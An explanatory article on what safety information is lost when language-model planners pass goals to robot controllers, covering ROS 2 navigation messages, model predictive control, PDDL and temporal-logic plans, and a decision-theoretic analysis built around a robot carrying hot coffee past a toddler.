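# What safety information is lost between language-model planners and robot controllers

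## How a language-model planner passes work to a robot controller

Robots that follow instructions in ordinary language usually run two kinds of program. A planner, now often a language model or a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text), interprets the instruction and the scene and decides what the robot should do. A controller turns that decision into motor commands, many times a second. The planner sends its decisions to the controller as small messages in an agreed format, called an interface. A planner may have inferred that a cup is full, that a child is nearby and that one of its own inferences is uncertain, but send only a destination. Whether the omission is dangerous depends on what information is missing and whether the controller can get it another way.

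Developers split the work partly so that they can reuse motion software that robot makers have already tested. *Towards Embodied Agentic AI* (Salimpour, Fu and colleagues, 2025) surveys projects in which the language model calls the robot's existing functions and leaves the underlying software unchanged. The two parts also use different information. A language model has learned from its training text that coffee scalds and that toddlers wander. A controller works from the robot's geometry, its motor limits and fresh sensor readings, and doesn't represent facts like these.

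### Two speeds

The bigger reason is speed. Peng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Brain, Fast Planner*, connected a vision-language model to a four-wheeled delivery robot on campus sidewalks. The model needs one to three seconds per query, while the control loop runs at 5 to 20 Hz (times per second). When they timed nine models on the same task, the median answer took anywhere from 1.7 to 22 seconds. At the robot's top speed of half a metre per second, three seconds is a metre and a half of sidewalk. (The "fast planner" of their title is a small network that proposes short paths. In the terms used above it belongs to the controller.)

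Indoors, the gap is smaller but still large. *Ground Slow, Move Fast* (Wei, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes DualVLN, a navigation system in which a planner with 7 billion parameters picks a target point in the camera image about twice a second. A much smaller learned policy turns that point into a path of 32 waypoints, 30 times a second, and on real robots another program steers the robot along the path. The controller is therefore often several layers of programs, each running faster than the one above it.

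Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Robots*, compare what the upper layer passes down, and how often, across some two dozen systems. Four of them give an idea of the range:

| System | What the planner sends | How often | What runs below |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReKep | Formulas constraining marked points on objects | Once per task | A solver at about 10 Hz, position control at 20 Hz |
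| HAMSTER | A path of a few points drawn on the image | Once per episode | A learned policy |
| Hi Robot | A short instruction in words | About once a second, or when the user interrupts | A learned policy |
| Helix | A vector of numbers with no human-readable meaning | 7–9 Hz | A learned policy at 200 Hz |

The third and fourth rows show a trade-off. Learned vectors carry more information than text or paths, as Qin and colleagues note, but people can't inspect them on the way to the controller as they can text and paths.

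Delay is itself a safety problem. *Token-Wise Latent Streaming from Slow Reasoners to Fast Planners* (2026) notes that where pedestrians keep moving, a manoeuvre that was safe when the model started reasoning may be unsafe by the time the answer arrives. Peng and colleagues measured a similar effect on five outdoor routes. When their robot followed the model's last answer until the next one came, the human supervisor had to take over 8.15 times per 100 metres, compared with 3.49 times with no vision-language model. The rate fell to 0.87 when the robot made a fresh choice of path that took the old answer into account, with less weight as the answer aged. *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026) found that letting the robot move while the planner runs reduced spending on planning, but the robot completed fewer tasks than when it waited.

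A fast lower layer alone does not keep people safe. When Wei and colleagues placed simulated humans along their robot's route, DualVLN's success rate fell from 64.3% to 37.2%. Its human collision rate was 35.4%, against 36.4% for an older system that uses a single model for everything, so the two-speed design made almost no difference on this measure.

A planner doesn't always need a separate controller, since large models can now steer a robot arm fairly directly. Qin and colleagues report a test on 20 manipulation tasks in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, succeeded 90.0% of the time when it chose every movement itself, with an execution time of 10.5 minutes. When it could hand steps to a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a single learned model that maps images and instructions directly to robot actions, the time dropped to 4.4 minutes and success to 58.3%. In another test, on a benchmark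 called RoboDojo, Astra scored 15.56% alone, 5.83% when it gave the VLA policy a subgoal and left the policy to carry it out, and 23.61% when it could correct each movement the policy proposed. The policy scored only 6.91% on its own in the RoboDojo test, so a weak policy would explain the low score with subgoals about as well as a lack of information in the subgoals would. Both tests measured task completion, not harm.

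### Three kinds of message

Most readable messages from planner to controller take one of three forms.

- A symbolic goal is a goal or step in a fixed vocabulary: `on(mug, table)`.
- A cost function is a formula that gives each possible motion a number, which the controller tries to make small. The planner often sends only the weights: `{"pitch": 15.0, "forward": 3.0, "speed_target": 0.30}`.
- A reference trajectory is a timed path for the controller to follow: `[(0.2 s, 0.1 m, 0.0 m), (0.4 s, 0.2 m, 0.0 m), ...]`.

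The path has 20 points at intervals of 0.2 seconds, the spacing that Peng and colleagues use. The weights are default values from a tracked rescue robot that climbs stairs, described in *Language-Guided Terrain-Adaptive Neural MPC for Autonomous Traversal of Articulated Tracked Robots* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

That robot is also a convenient place to see model predictive control (MPC), the method by which many controllers act on a cost function. The robot has movable flippers at front and rear. Every tenth of a second its controller measures the robot's current state. Using a learned model of how the robot moves over the terrain ahead, it predicts where different sequences of commands would lead over the next 12 steps of 0.1 seconds. Among the sequences that respect hard limits on speed and posture, it looks for the one with the lowest total cost. It then executes only the first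 command of that sequence, takes a new measurement and starts over. With the default weights, the cost of a single step looks like this:

`3.0 × (forward error)² + 0.5 × (height error)² + 15.0 × (pitch error)² + 5.0 × (front flipper error)² + 5.0 × (rear flipper error)² + small penalties on the commands`

Each error is the distance from a reference value. With angles in radians and distances in metres, a pitch error of 0.1 (about six degrees) adds the same penalty as being 22 centimetres off in the forward direction. The weights therefore determine how the controller trades one error against another, and a large enough reduction in other errors can outweigh any amount of tilt. A hard limit, or constraint, cannot be outweighed in this way. The language model in this system may change the weights and the speed limits but not the posture limits, and other software clips each change to a permitted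 range. The robot stands still while the model answers, which avoids acting on an outdated reply. The new values then stay in force until somebody gives another instruction.

Other MPC controllers plan over shorter horizons and consider fewer factors. The baseline MPC controller in *BarrierFormer* (2026) plans 20 steps covering 0.6 seconds, and its cost function includes only the distance to the goal and the effort of getting there. Another control loop commonly runs beneath MPC. *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (2026) describes this loop for manufacturing robots. It runs at 100 to 1000 Hz and converts the planned joint motion into actuator commands. It does no planning of its own, so it will not restore a precaution that never reached the MPC stage.

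Planners often write down more than they send. The vision-language model of Peng and colleagues returns four fields: an action, the number of the path it selected, a list of critical objects, and a reason. In one of their cases it picked path 41, listed a pedestrian as the critical object, and gave as part of its reason that the path kept a respectful distance from that person. The robot then scores its fresh candidate paths like this:

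`new score = own score + weight × decay with age × similarity to the selected path`

The formula has no term for the pedestrian or for the model's reason for choosing the path. If the model had picked path 41 because the paving was smoother, the robot would have steered the same way.

### The ROS 2 navigation goal, field by field

A message in everyday use shows how little can pass. ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, is a widely used open framework for robot software, and Nav2 is its navigation package. Salimpour and colleagues describe connectors that let a chat assistant such as Claude send ROS goals directly. To make a robot drive somewhere, the sender fills in a `NavigateToPose` goal. ROS's *NavigateToPose* definition, in the release called Jazzy, has these fields:

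| Part | Field | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (down) | `pose` | Target position and orientation, with the name of the coordinate frame and a time stamp |
| Goal (down) | `behavior_tree` | Path to a file describing how to navigate; if empty, the default |
| Feedback (up) | `current_pose` | Where the robot is |
| Feedback (up) | `navigation_time`, `estimated_time_remaining` | Time used and time left |
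| Feedback (up) | `number_of_recoveries` | How often the robot has had to get itself unstuck |
| Feedback (up) | `distance_remaining` | Approximate distance to the target |
| Result (up) | `error_code`, `error_msg` | Whether the drive succeeded, and if not, why |

The example code in Nav2's *NavigateToPose Action* page sets the frame to `map`, x to 2.0, y to 1.0 and the orientation to straight ahead, and leaves the behaviour tree empty. This is a complete goal, and it has no field for speed, what the robot is carrying, who is in the room, how confident the sender is or when the instruction expires.

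The `behavior_tree` field partly solves this problem. If an engineer had written a navigation file for hot drinks in advance, a planner could name it in that field. The same ROS package also defines a separate speed-limit message, which a planner could send if somebody built it to do so. Otherwise the robot drives with the settings its installer configured. One of Nav2's controllers, a form of MPC, samples 1,000 candidate trajectories at a time, each 2.8 seconds long by default, and rates them with scoring functions called critics. The installer chooses the critics in a configuration file, presumably long before the robot receives a particular request.

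### A mug of coffee for Ana

Suppose someone tells a household robot to carry a mug of hot coffee to Ana, who is sitting across a room in which a toddler is playing. From the instruction, the camera image and general knowledge, the planner arrives at the following:

- the destination: the coffee goes to Ana;
- the contents: the mug is full and has no lid;
- the manner: the mug must stay upright, and the robot must move slowly;
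- the toddler: the child may move;
- the condition: the robot needs to make a detour round the child only while the mug is full;
- the doubt: there are two mugs, and the planner is unsure which one the speaker means.

Once the robot has picked up a mug, a `NavigateToPose` goal with default settings conveys only the destination, a point on the map near Ana. The planner would send the same goal if the mug were empty or the toddler were asleep upstairs. An interface is lossy when it carries the same message for situations the planner could tell apart, and this one loses nearly everything that makes the errand delicate. The robot will still try not to hit the child, because Nav2 includes obstacle avoidance, but it will move at its ordinary speed and keep its ordinary distance.

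### What a controller can judge for itself

Not hitting the child and not scalding the child are different kinds of safety. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. Action safety means that the robot's physical motion stays within defined limits, with no collisions, no joint pushed past its range and no excessive force. Decision safety means that the action suits the objects and the situation. The paper's example rules include keeping soft toys off hot stoves and not pouring coffee too fast. Human-centered safety means that people find the robot's behaviour predictable, understandable and trustworthy, and that it matches what they intended.

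Of these, a controller can judge only action safety from its own sensors. Joint encoders, force sensors and range finders supply the measurements, but an engineer has to define in advance which states count as unsafe, and the controller needs a reasonably accurate model of how the robot moves. For decision safety, Kim and colleagues point out that a safety filter, a component that checks each command against physical constraints, cannot infer that handing someone a knife is dangerous in context. The sensors don't capture human-centered safety either, since a range finder can measure how far away Ana is but not what she expects.

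The coffee errand involves all three kinds of safety. Avoiding a collision with the toddler is a matter of action safety. Keeping the mug upright is a matter of decision safety, because the controller can measure the gripper's tilt very precisely but gets the same reading whether the mug holds coffee or pencils. The doubt about the two mugs concerns the speaker's intent, so it falls mainly under human-centered safety, though Kim and colleagues note that ambiguous intent also affects decision safety.

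A controller can respond to a hazard it cannot recognise if someone translates that hazard into terms it can use. Kim and colleagues imagine a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. They propose giving the controller a keep-out region around the child, with a radius of, say, 1.0 metre because of the heat, instead of the 0.3 metres that would be enough if collision were the only risk. The controller can then slow down, take another route and put the pan down farther away, without any information about heat. The case is a thought experiment in a position paper, and the two distances are illustrative, not measured. In their design, a separate monitoring layer keeps the region up to date. If the planner sent the radius only once, the robot would still keep a metre away from the child after the pan had cooled.

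## When lost information matters and cannot be recovered

Mathematically, an interface is a function `f` that assigns a message `f(s)` to each situation `s` the planner can distinguish. It loses information when it is many-to-one, meaning that `f(s) = f(t)` for two different situations `s` and `t`. All the situations that share a message form a cell. On the coffee errand, "full mug, toddler on the floor" and "empty mug, toddler asleep upstairs" are in the same cell because the planner sends the same map point for both.

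A controller that receives only the message must treat every situation in a cell alike. Even if it chooses its response at random, the odds are the same for every situation in the cell. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, prove that processing a message can never improve the best result a controller can get from it. Suppose a program rewrites the message and the controller acts on the rewritten version. A controller with the original message could run the same program and act identically, so the rewriting adds no new options. The same limit applies to a bigger neural network between planner and motors, and to a second language model that tries to fill in the missing details, if the message is its only input.

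Such a component can still guess, for example by assuming that every mug is full and slowing the robot down. That is a sensible default in a home with a toddler, but it also makes the robot carry empty mugs slowly.

### Harmless compression

Most of the information an interface drops can be lost without harm. The planner needn't send the mug's colour, since the robot should carry a blue mug exactly as it carries a red one. Walsh (2026), in *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression*, states the general rule that two situations can share a message without making the controller's choice worse exactly when they require the same best action. If their best actions differ, a controller that gets the same message for both will choose wrongly in at least one of them. When all the situations that share a message have the same best action, the controller can take that action, so a message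 needs no more possible values than the controller has actions. For a controller that can go fast, go slowly or stop and ask, three values are enough, however much the planner has worked out about Ana, the toddler and the coffee.

The size of a message is a poor guide to whether it is adequate. A `NavigateToPose` goal uses seven numbers for position and orientation, but none of them shows whether a mug is full, which a single bit could do. Adding a confidence field may not help either. In Walsh's example, a system is 90% confident of its conclusion in two cases, one with evidence from a sound source and the other with evidence from a fragile one. Counting the harm from mistakes, acting is worth 0.50 with the sound source and −0.10 with the fragile one, while checking first is worth 0.35 in both cases. The system should act in the first case and check in the second, but a message containing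 only the conclusion and the 90% figure is the same for both.

### What one missing bit costs

Li and Shen's analysis puts a number on the harm. It needs a list of situations with their probabilities, a list of actions, and a loss for each combination, meaning a number that is lower when the outcome is better. These are invented losses for the coffee errand:

| | Go fast | Go slowly | Stop and ask |
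|---|---|---|---|
| Mug is empty | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Mug is full | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Suppose half of the mugs are full. A controller with full information moves quickly with the empty ones and slowly with the full ones, for an average loss of `0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05`. A controller that gets the same message for both has to pick one action for all of them. Its average loss would be 0.50 if it moved quickly, 0.15 if it moved slowly and 0.35 if it asked, so its best choice is always to move slowly. The missing bit adds 0.10 to the average loss per errand, so a sensor or an extra field that revealed the contents would be worth at most 0.10 per errand on the same scale.

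The same calculation works for any interface with a finite number of messages:

`lowest average loss = sum over messages of the minimum over actions of [ sum over situations of P(situation) × P(message given situation) × loss(situation, action) ]`

The figure for the interface comes from choosing, for each message, the action with the lowest total loss across the situations that can produce that message. The full-information figure comes from choosing the action with the lowest loss separately in every situation. Li and Shen call an interface decision-sufficient when the two figures are equal.

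### Missing information or a poor controller

A robot may perform badly because of a poor interface, a poor controller or both. To separate these causes, Li and Shen compare four average losses, which they call risks. The coffee robot can illustrate all four if we add two more limitations. Its controller has no slow setting, so it can only go fast or ask, and after training, it always goes fast.

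| What is being judged | Choice | Average loss | Increase and its cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best controller with full information | Fast if empty, slowly if full | 0.05 | |
| Best controller with only the message | Always slowly | 0.15 | 0.10, missing information |
| Best rule open to this controller | Always ask | 0.35 | 0.20, restricted rules |
| Rule it actually learned | Always fast | 0.50 | 0.15, imperfect fitting |

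Better training could reduce the loss from 0.50 to 0.35, and a slow setting could reduce it to 0.15. Reducing it further requires changing what the controller can observe. Most robot experiments, including the RoboDojo test described earlier, report only the equivalent of the bottom row.

### Three situations that no single action suits

An engineer might check a cell by taking its situations two at a time and asking whether some action suits both. This can miss a conflict. Li and Shen give an example with three situations and three ways to respond to a request, where 0 marks a best response and 1 a wrong one:

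| | Ask | Decline | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Situation 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Situation 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Asking suits situations 1 and 2, assisting suits 1 and 3, and declining suits 2 and 3. Every pair of situations therefore shares a best response, but no response suits all three. Choosing at random spreads the loss across the situations without removing it. Giving each response a probability of one third spreads it most evenly, with an expected loss of one third in every situation.

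The conflict arises because every situation has two equally good responses. Walsh's rule avoids it by breaking ties in advance, so that only one action counts as best. Li and Shen prove that when ties stay open, any conflicting group of situations contains a conflicting subset no larger than the number of actions. With three actions, an engineer who checks all pairs and triples will find every conflict. Li and Shen constructed this example, and a candidate they found by searching natural-language cases disappeared when they retested it, so there is no estimate of how often such conflicts occur in practice.

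### Gaps measured in language models

In Li and Shen's experiments, the controller steers a language model's text replies rather than a robot. For each request, it chooses whether to ask for clarification, decline or assist, and the model then writes the reply. The controller's input comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activity as a set of features, few of which are active at once. In the main comparison, the controller receives only the on/off states of two selected features, with or without the text of the policy that governs the request.

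Two people rated the replies from SmolLM2, a small language model, for safety, adherence to the policy, usefulness, factual accuracy and overall quality. Li and Shen combined the ratings into a loss between 0 and 1. The table gives the missing-information gap, which is how much the restricted input raises the lowest achievable average loss. Li and Shen trained two autoencoders and tested both on each set of situations, so each set has two rows, always in the same order.

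| Situations | Gap with two features | Gap with two features and policy text |
|---|---|---|
| 96 from policy areas kept out of fitting | 0.1484 | 0.1166 |
| The same 96 | 0.1334 | 0.1082 |
| 80 that include areas used in fitting | 0.0776 | 0.0345 |
| The same 80 | 0.0990 | 0.0353 |

The policy text reduced the gap each time but never closed it. The 96 situations are the better test because their policy areas were not used to select the features.

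Li and Shen illustrate such averages with a pair of requests they picked after seeing the data. One request is for an acknowledgment, an accessible meeting and a referral, and the other is for fabricated supporting documents. The same policy governs both requests, and both features are off in each case. Assisting has a loss of 0 for the legitimate request and 0.8 for the fabrication, while declining has losses of 0.525 and 0.1, respectively. If the two requests are equally likely and must get the same response, declining both is best, with an average loss of 0.3125. Choosing the best response to each request separately would reduce the average loss to 0.05.

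They also measured all three causes of excess loss in another model, Qwen2.5, using automatic scores and 16 features. Missing information accounted for 0.060 of the excess, restricted rules for 0.047 and imperfect fitting for 0.022. Richer rules could reduce the restricted-rule part to zero. In a separate comparison, fitting on all 144 available situations instead of 16 reduced the fitting part from 0.130 to zero. Neither change can reduce the part due to missing information.

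The method also applies to robots, but the sizes of these gaps don't. The sizes depend on the particular features, and two well-chosen bits would be enough to choose among three responses. The gaps also measure rated quality, which includes safety as one component. On the safety ratings alone, with the policy text supplied, the gaps for the 96 situations were 0.0521 and 0.0312.

### Rare hazards disappear in averages

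Suppose now that only one mug in twenty is full. Without knowing the contents, the controller has an average loss of 0.05 if it always goes fast, 0.195 if it always goes slowly and 0.395 if it always asks, so it does best to go fast. Knowing the contents would reduce the average loss to 0.005. The gap is 0.045, less than half the gap when full and empty mugs were equally common. But the robot now carries every full mug past the toddler at full speed. For a full mug, that is the worst of its three options, with a loss of 1.0 compared with 0.1 for the best option. When half the mugs were full, it carried every mug slowly. If full mugs become rarer still, the average gap shrinks towards zero, but the loss for each full mug stays at 1.0.

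The problem comes partly from the loss figures, which make a fast trip with a full mug only five times as bad as a slow trip with an empty one. If the designer raised the loss for the fast trip with a full mug from 1.0 to anything above 3.9, going slowly would become the best common choice again. The full mugs would be safe, but the nineteen trips in twenty with an empty mug would be needlessly slow. While the interface is lossy, the designer can only choose whether the full-mug or the empty-mug trips are made at the wrong speed.

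Another remedy is to judge the interface by its worst case. Li and Shen define the regret of an action as its loss above the best available in that situation, and look for the single action whose largest regret across situations is smallest. Always going fast has a largest regret of 0.9, when the mug is full, compared with 0.2 for always going slowly, when the mug is empty. Going slowly is therefore the better single action by this standard, however likely a full mug is. They prove that the average gap never exceeds the smallest achievable worst-case regret, but it can be far lower when the bad case is rare. The worst case seems the better test for physical hazards, though both measures leave out any hazard that nobody listed among the possible situations.

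### What the controller's own sensors can add

The controller can recover a distinction missing from the planner's message if its sensors detect it. It then fails to distinguish two situations only when they produce the same message and the same sensor readings. A robot arm can, for example, weigh what it holds. In *Estimating Properties of Solid Particles Inside Container Using Touch Sensing* (2023), a force sensor at the wrist measures the change in vertical force when the robot lifts a container, and subtracting the container's own weight, measured in advance, gives the weight of the contents. Instead of a wrist sensor, *Pouring by Feel* (2023) uses torque sensors in the arm's joints and touch sensors at the fingertips to track how much has left a container during pouring, although joint readings are noisier than those from a wrist sensor.

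Even an unreliable reading helps. Suppose the robot's estimate of "full" or "empty" is right nine times in ten, and one mug in twenty is full. The best rule is to go slowly when the reading indicates a full mug and fast otherwise. Although the average loss falls only from 0.05 to 0.0285, nine in ten full mugs now travel slowly, where none did before. One in ten empty mugs also travels slowly as a result.

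The robot can weigh the mug only after lifting it, which is too late to affect its grasp. Weight also doesn't distinguish hot coffee from cold water. Some other measurements would be unwise while carrying a drink. The robot in *Estimating Properties of Solid Particles Inside Container Using Touch Sensing* tilted the container by up to 60 degrees and shook it to estimate how high the contents stood. The controller also needs a written or trained rule that connects weight to speed. If the sensor works but no such rule exists, the remaining loss comes from the controller's restricted rules, and either adding the rule or changing the message could fix it. Some information can't be sensed at all, such as the planner's doubt about which mug the speaker meant.

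*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026), a working draft on agents with limited observation, proves that the extra source can remove all uncertainty about the missing distinction only if it carries, on average, at least as many bits as the existing observations leave unresolved. That is one bit if full and empty mugs are equally common, and about 0.29 bits if one mug in twenty is full. Counting bits therefore has the same weakness as averaging losses, because the rarer the hazard, the less information seems to be missing.

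A larger test of what side information can do uses camera images. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, gave differently worded instructions to VLA policies on 120 simulated manipulation tasks. The strongest policy succeeded 38.0% of the time when the instruction named every action, object and destination. Its success rate fell by 2.8 percentage points when it had to match descriptions such as "the bin on the left" to the scene, by 11.1 points when the instruction left out the object and destination, and by 15.2 points when the instruction stated only a purpose, such as wanting the objects sorted by colour.

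This fits the idea that a robot can recover visible details by looking but has trouble working out what someone wants. However, Xu and Wu kept each policy fixed, so their figures reflect both missing information and the policy's failure to make inferences from cues it did have. That failure can have a large effect. One policy's success rose from 8.2% to 19.5% when it received the same fully specified steps one at a time instead of all at once. The study also concerns messages from people to policies, and it measures task success, not safety.

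### Blackwell's comparison and state abstraction

*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) compares sources of information by the decisions they allow. It calls these sources experiments, which can be any way of observing an unknown state of the world. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it can attain every risk that the other can. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever a random process could generate the second experiment's results from those of the first, without observing the world again. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed a restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes.

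Many pairs of interfaces can't be ranked by whether one is at least as good as the other in every decision problem. For example, an interface that reports a mug's contents is better for some errands than one that reports a toddler's position, and worse for others. Decision sufficiency is a weaker requirement because it fixes one set of actions and losses, but an unchanged interface can stop meeting it. A mug's colour is irrelevant until someone in the household starts keeping decaf in the blue mug. The message then needs another field, and an explicit contract between planner and controller is one way to require it.

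*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) limits how much an agent can lose over a whole sequence of decisions by treating similar states as one. The agent collects a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Two states are merged only if, for every action, the long-run value of taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards differs between them by at most `ε`. The agent then loses at most `2ε / (1 − γ)²` of long-run value, where `γ`, a number below 1, is how much the agent values a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. With `γ = 0.9`, the limit is 200 times `ε`. With `γ = 0.99`, it is 20,000 times `ε`, and because the total value can't exceed 100, it guarantees nothing once `ε` reaches 0.005. The guarantee is therefore weak for long tasks unless the merged states are nearly identical, but it applies in every state, including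 rare ones. Full and empty mugs could not be merged under a small `ε`, however likely each is, because the loss from going fast differs between them by 1.0.

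## Symbolic goals and plans

A symbolic goal can lose information in two ways. Its vocabulary may have no term for a fact, such as whether a mug is full, or the planner may omit or misuse a term that exists. A better language model helps only with the second problem.

### From instruction to skill calls

*Robot Planning via LLM Proposals and Symbolic Verification* (2026) describes a complete chain for a simulated robot arm:

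1. A vision-language model summarises the camera image as objects, colours and rough positions.
2. A language model turns the summary and the task into a formal description. It contains predicates (properties and relations that are either true or false), possible actions and a goal.
3. A conventional search program looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and a validator checks the result.
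4. Another language model writes code for any skill that the plan needs and the robot lacks.
5. The robot calls the skills in order, and motion-planning software works out how the arm moves.

If step 3 fails, the language model receives the error and tries again, up to eight times. The system completed about 71 to 75% of its tasks in a grid world and with the simulated arm. On the coffee errand, the system could lose safety information as early as step 1, because a summary of objects, colours and positions needn't include whether a mug is full or hot.

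The formal description is in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which researchers have used since the late 1990s. A domain file defines the predicates and actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can take it, and effects, which it makes true or false. A problem file lists the objects, the facts at the start and the goal. Here is a shortened version for the coffee errand:

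```
; domain
(:predicates (robot-at ?p) (next-to ?p ?q) (mug-at ?m ?p) (person-at ?h ?p)
             (holding ?m) (has ?h ?m) (full ?m) (child-near ?p))
(:action move
  :parameters (?p ?q)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?p) (next-to ?p ?q))
  :effect (and (robot-at ?q) (not (robot-at ?p))))

; problem
(:init (robot-at counter) (mug-at mug1 counter) (mug-at mug2 counter)
       (full mug1) (person-at ana sofa) (child-near rug)
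       (next-to counter rug) (next-to rug sofa)
       (next-to counter window) (next-to window sofa))
(:goal (has ana mug1))
```

With similar definitions for picking up and handing over, a search program could return the plan `pick-up mug1`, `move counter rug`, `move rug sofa`, `hand-over mug1 ana`. The plan is valid, but it takes a full mug across the rug where the toddler is playing. The problem file contains both `(full mug1)` and `(child-near rug)`, but neither the preconditions nor the goal use them, so they can't affect the search. The route past the window has the same number of steps, so the program might have picked it by chance.

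Each step then becomes a skill call. `move counter rug` might become a `NavigateToPose` goal with a point on the rug, which doesn't include the facts that the mug is full and the child is near the rug. An engineer could rule out this move by adding a precondition to `move` that forbids entering a place near the child while holding a full mug, which would leave only the window route valid.

*Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (Byrd, Rivera and colleagues, 2025) treats the inner workings of each skill as irrelevant to planning and presents this as an advantage, since engineers can install a better skill without changing the planner. This separation also leaves speed, force and tilt to whoever wrote the skill, unless the skill takes them as arguments.

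### Rules about the whole errand

A basic PDDL goal describes only the final state, so it can't rule out a dangerous route. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes the whole sequence of states. Besides *and*, *or*, *not* and *if … then*, it has four main operators, which English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, set out along with a benchmark:

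- `G p` (always): `p` is true at every step.
- `F p` (eventually): `p` is true at some step.
- `X p` (next): `p` is true at the next step.
- `p U q` (until): `q` becomes true at some step, and `p` is true at every step before that.

For the coffee errand, a planner could write:

`F ana_has_mug1 & G (carrying_full_mug -> !near_child)`

The formula requires that Ana eventually have the mug and that the robot stay away from the child whenever it is carrying a full mug. Because the formula includes the condition for the detour, the rule stops applying once the mug is empty. Guardrails such as RoboGuard express safety rules in the same logic.

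"Always" covers only the steps in the sequence, though, and a step in a task plan is usually a whole action. A rule such as `G upright_mug1` would be satisfied if the mug were upright before and after a `move`, even if the robot tilted it during the move.

Signal temporal logic deals with this by using measured quantities and clock time. A rule could require the robot's speed to stay below 0.3 metres per second until the handover. A robustness score shows by how much a motion meets or breaks the rule, so a top speed of 0.25 metres per second would leave a margin of 0.05. *T³ Planner* (Li and Zhao, 2025) computes this score from the sampled positions of a simulated robot and asks the language model to try again when the score is negative. To use the method, someone has to supply a signal to measure and a number to compare it with.

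### Omitted constraints and missing terms

With the PDDL vocabulary above, plus the LTL rule, the planner's conclusions about the coffee errand divide as follows:

| What the planner worked out | How it could express this | Cause if it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| The coffee goes to Ana | `(has ana mug1)` | Omission |
| The mug is full | `(full mug1)` | Omission |
| The toddler is near the rug | `(child-near rug)` | Omission |
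| The detour applies only while the mug is full | The LTL rule | Omission |
| The mug has no lid | No term | Vocabulary |
| The toddler may move | No term | Vocabulary |
| The mug must stay upright | No term | Vocabulary |
| The robot must move slowly | No term | Vocabulary |
| The speaker may mean the other mug | No term | Vocabulary |

An engineer can add terms, some more easily than others. A predicate for "has no lid" takes one line, but an action called `move-slowly` is useful only if somebody also builds a skill that moves slowly and decides how slow that is. True-or-false terms also do not record how full a mug is or how hard to grip it, so a half-full mug and one filled to the brim are both `full`. PDDL 2.1 extends the language with numbers and durations, which help with speed and force if the skills accept them.

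The toddler's movement is harder to include because classical planning assumes that only the robot's actions change the world. Classical planning also has no direct way to express the doubt about the mugs. A goal that accepts `mug1` or `mug2` would mean either mug will do, which is not what the planner concluded.

The LTL formula also omits the priority between rules. Its `&` makes both halves compulsory. If the toddler climbs onto Ana's lap, no plan can satisfy the formula, and it doesn't specify whether the robot should wait, give up or approach with extra care. PDDL3, another extension, lets an engineer express a ranking of rules as numerical penalties for broken preferences.

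A planner could at least report that a term is missing. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested this with 90 plain-language goals for video-game testing. The supplied PDDL vocabulary could not express 45 of them, including "Eliminate a bot with a shotgun" and several with time limits. A translator could easily write a goal to eliminate the bot and leave out the shotgun, much as it could send the coffee to Ana and leave out "slowly".

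The six language models that Balyo and colleagues tested were right 92 to 96% of the time. Each wrote a goal for two to four of the 45 requests that were inexpressible as goals, and the 540 answers contained only one syntax error. The models wrote goals for inexpressible requests much more often with an earlier prompt. Balyo and colleagues reduced these errors by listing reasons why a goal might be inexpressible. The final prompt also gave the models a set phrase for reporting the problem, whereas a robot planner that can only fill in a goal cannot report it.

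Even this test missed some lost information. It counts "Collect 40000 resources as fast as possible" as expressible, although the prompt allowed only a goal clause in reply. A goal clause can require 40,000 resources, but it can't make the search prefer a faster plan.

### How often translations get the meaning wrong

In an early study, *Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 could fill in suitable tableware for "Set a table for two" but failed on commands such as "Put the pen into the box that has three books". More recent benchmarks check separately whether the output is well formed and whether it has the right meaning. For LTL, *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) counts a formula as correct if exactly the same sequences of states satisfy it and the reference formula,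 which the software Spot can check automatically.

*LTLGuard* (2026) tested small models with and without aids such as a grammar that blocks invalid output. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) combines a trained translator with a grammar and a repair step. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026), Rosa, Santos and colleagues asked models to write complete PDDL problem files from descriptions of about 60 standard planning puzzles, with up to two rounds of repair. The table shows their results for prompts without worked examples.

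| Source | System | Output | Well formed | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LTLGuard* | Mistral-7B with all aids | LTL | 92.8% | 38.5% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | Its own translator | LTL | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| Rosa and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | PDDL | 100% | 26.7% |
| Rosa and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | PDDL | 100% | 93.2% |
| Rosa and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | PDDL | 100% | 100% |

The three sources used different tests, so only the last three rows are directly comparable. They suggest that the large gap between form and meaning was mostly a weakness of small or older models, at least when problem descriptions are fairly formal and close in structure to the files the models have to write, as they were in these tests.

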